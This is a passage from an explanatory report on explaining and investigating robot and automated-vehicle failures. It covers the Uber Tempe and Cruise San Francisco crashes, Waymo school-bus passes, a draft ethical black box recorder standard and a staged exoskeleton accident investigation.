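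The researchers expected ChatGPT to do poorly, but it answered a wide range of questions. They found no information on whether anyone had taken steps to make its explanations match its actual reasons. The service robot's log, by contrast, comes directly from the planning software and is trustworthy, but a developer has to turn it into an answer. Waiting for a developer might suit an accident investigator, who has weeks to work on a case, but not a customer who wants to know why the coffee is late.

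The scoresheet shows this difference in reliability, but its two ratings are too coarse for language models, whose stated reasons are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The high ratings are also based on how the explanations are produced, not on tests of individual answers. The learning agents' answers describe what the agents are likely to do, so even a reliable answer might not explain what happened on a particular occasion.

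Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge that only they have used the scoresheet. They propose trying it with people in different roles and using it to specify requirements, for example for a bank's loan system.

### Tempe, 2018: a detailed log and its gaps

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used Uber's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision.

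| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified her by lidar, a laser scanner, as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
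| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The log shows what the software did, but investigators also needed to know its rules. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes them. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

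Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually and relied on the human operator.

Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor information, so the investigation depended heavily on the company's cooperation. Investigators could check part of the data independently because Volvo's control modules had also recorded the car's movements. The two sets of records agreed.

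The recorders also left gaps. A camera showed that the operator looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, but her phone was out of view, so the footage didn't show what she was looking at. She said she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Records from video companies showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

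Volvo's recorder for driver-assistance systems recorded no data because Uber's software switched those systems off while it was driving. Volvo used simulations to estimate what the systems would have done. In 17 of 20 simulations, automatic braking avoided the collision, and in the other three the car hit the woman at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

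Investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Someone judging the operator by the video alone might have concluded that she had little chance of seeing the woman in time.

The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The car's data could show the results of these failings, but investigators also had to examine how the company worked.

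The log did not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. A post-hoc explanation, such as a feature attribution, might have pointed Uber's engineers to the sensor data responsible. It would have helped less to explain the crash, because the software's later decisions came largely from rules that Uber could describe directly.

A rerun of the recorded sensor data was more informative. Uber ran the data through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This resembles the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But the new version contained many changes, so the test didn't show which of them would have prevented the crash. Changing one rule at a time in the original software would have shown this better.

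The Tempe car recorded classifications, predicted paths and planned actions, which is far more than the simple event data recorders described by the IEEE Standards Association capture. But it might score only level 2 for investigators under IEEE 7001, because level 3 requires a log that follows an open or industry standard, and Uber's system was proprietary. The scale is cumulative, so the detailed log and playback tool could not make up for the lack of a standard format.

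### San Francisco, 2023: good records, poor disclosure

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The companies under scrutiny had commissioned both reports, so neither was an official investigation like the one in Tempe.

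Exponent traced the second movement to the software, which had misclassified the impact as a side collision. As a result, the car started to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising its position as an acceptable place to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person.

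If the taxi had been able to answer "Why did you just do that?", a faithful answer would have been that it had been in a side collision and was pulling over. That would have correctly described the software's reasons but not what had happened in the street. The answer could have helped an investigator find the error quickly, but it might have falsely reassured Cruise's remote staff, who connected to the car while it was still moving.

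The records also support different judgements of the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But it calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman if its software had sent a brake command at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she had just landed in its lane. The taxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before the impact.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines in the published reports and drew attention to earlier events. The taxi had more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The paths it calculated for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. As with SHAP values, the result of such an analysis depends on the baseline, which here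 could be an ordinary driver, a very careful one or the best the machine could have done, and a feature attribution couldn't determine which of these is right.

Cruise had the data but failed to communicate them properly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video without pointing out the dragging, and in three of them connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. A later forensic review couldn't establish which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the meetings. Fortune (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its duty to inform regulators.

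The IEEE 7001 levels for investigators wouldn't have prevented this, because they cover what a system records, not how the company presents those records. The standard's definition of transparency is more demanding, because it requires information in a form meaningful to the recipient. Showing a video that stalls, without mentioning its most important few seconds, does not meet that requirement.

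A more recent case shows that explaining a car's behavior may require information from outside the car. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Texas and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already issued a recall in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. An explanation of the driving software might correctly point to the assistant's answer, but investigators would need to know what the assistant could see to find out why that answer was wrong.

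### A draft standard for robot recorders

Robots lacked a standard for data recorders, so Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft of an open specification for robots that interact with people, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. An "ethical black box" is a recorder, in software or hardware, that stores what a robot sensed, decided and did. They call it ethical because they think using such robots without a recorder would be irresponsible.

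The draft defines three types of record:

| Record | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | 1 | The robot, its manufacturer and the contact details of the person responsible |
| Data data | 1 | How many records the box holds, and the dates of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | Many | Sensor readings, movements, camera images, sound, commands, replies and decisions |

Each decision has a numerical code and a space for a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records "obstacle detected" as the reason. Level 4 for investigators requires this kind of information. But the fields for decisions, sensor readings and movements are all optional, so a manufacturer could follow the format and still record very little. An assessor should therefore check what a log contains as well as whether it follows the standard.

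If a language model controlled the robot, the manufacturer could store the model's explanation of its own decision as the reason, but that explanation might be false. For RoboTED, the fields for sound and text would be more useful. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an earlier proposal from the same research group, recommends recording both the raw sound and the speech recogniser's text for robots that take spoken commands. An investigator could then tell whether the robot had misheard.

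When the box is full, new records replace the oldest ones. The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds. At that rate, a 400-record box would hold about 13 minutes of data, so someone would have to stop the recording or copy the data soon after an accident. Recording every two seconds also captures little detail in a fast accident. In Tempe, only two or three records would have covered the time from first detection to impact. Social robots usually move more slowly than cars, but a fall or a collision with a person can take less than two seconds.

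The draft also requires a checksum, a short code calculated from each record that helps reveal errors. The planned checksum isn't cryptographic, so it offers little protection against someone who changes a record and recalculates the code. Lawyers who rely on the log would need stronger protection.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. But the proposal also suggests using the recorder to answer users' "why" questions, which would require the robot to read its own log. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. One solution would be a separate program that reads a copy of the log and answers the user without sending anything to the robot's controls.

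### A staged accident

Winfield's research group has also staged accidents to test how well such recorders work in an investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer lift heavy objects. Volunteers played warehouse workers, managers and a paramedic. Two other volunteers, who hadn't seen the accident or the script, investigated it by interviewing the participants and reading the exoskeleton's log.

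In the story, a worker called Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, against his manager's advice. The exoskeleton stops responding while he is lifting a box, and the box falls on his face.

The investigators could explain the second accident with high confidence. All the readings in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, which they took as evidence of a complete loss of power. They were right, since the organisers had cut the power deliberately. The paper calls this evidence unambiguous but later acknowledges that a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. It therefore recommends a regular "heartbeat" signal to confirm that the robot is switched on and working. Paul's statement that the device had stopped responding also supported the investigators' conclusion.

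The investigators were much less sure whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't. But because of an unplanned fault, the recorder had captured nothing from the muscle activity sensors, so they couldn't rule out a push.

A post-hoc explanation would not have helped with either accident. The exoskeleton stopped because it had no power, not because a model made a poor decision. In the scuffle, an explanation of the arm's behaviour would have needed the muscle data, which were missing.

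The investigators also struggled to read the log. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they wanted a tool that could plot or replay the data, which level 5 for investigators provides. Their difficulty supports the need for that level, though the exercise involved only two people and the researchers who ran it had designed the recorder. The researchers didn't compare the result with an investigation that had no log, so the exercise can't measure how much the recorder improved the findings.

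Afterwards, the investigators said they should have examined the log before the interviews, because doing so would have helped them ask better questions. They also saw a risk in starting with the log, since it can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.
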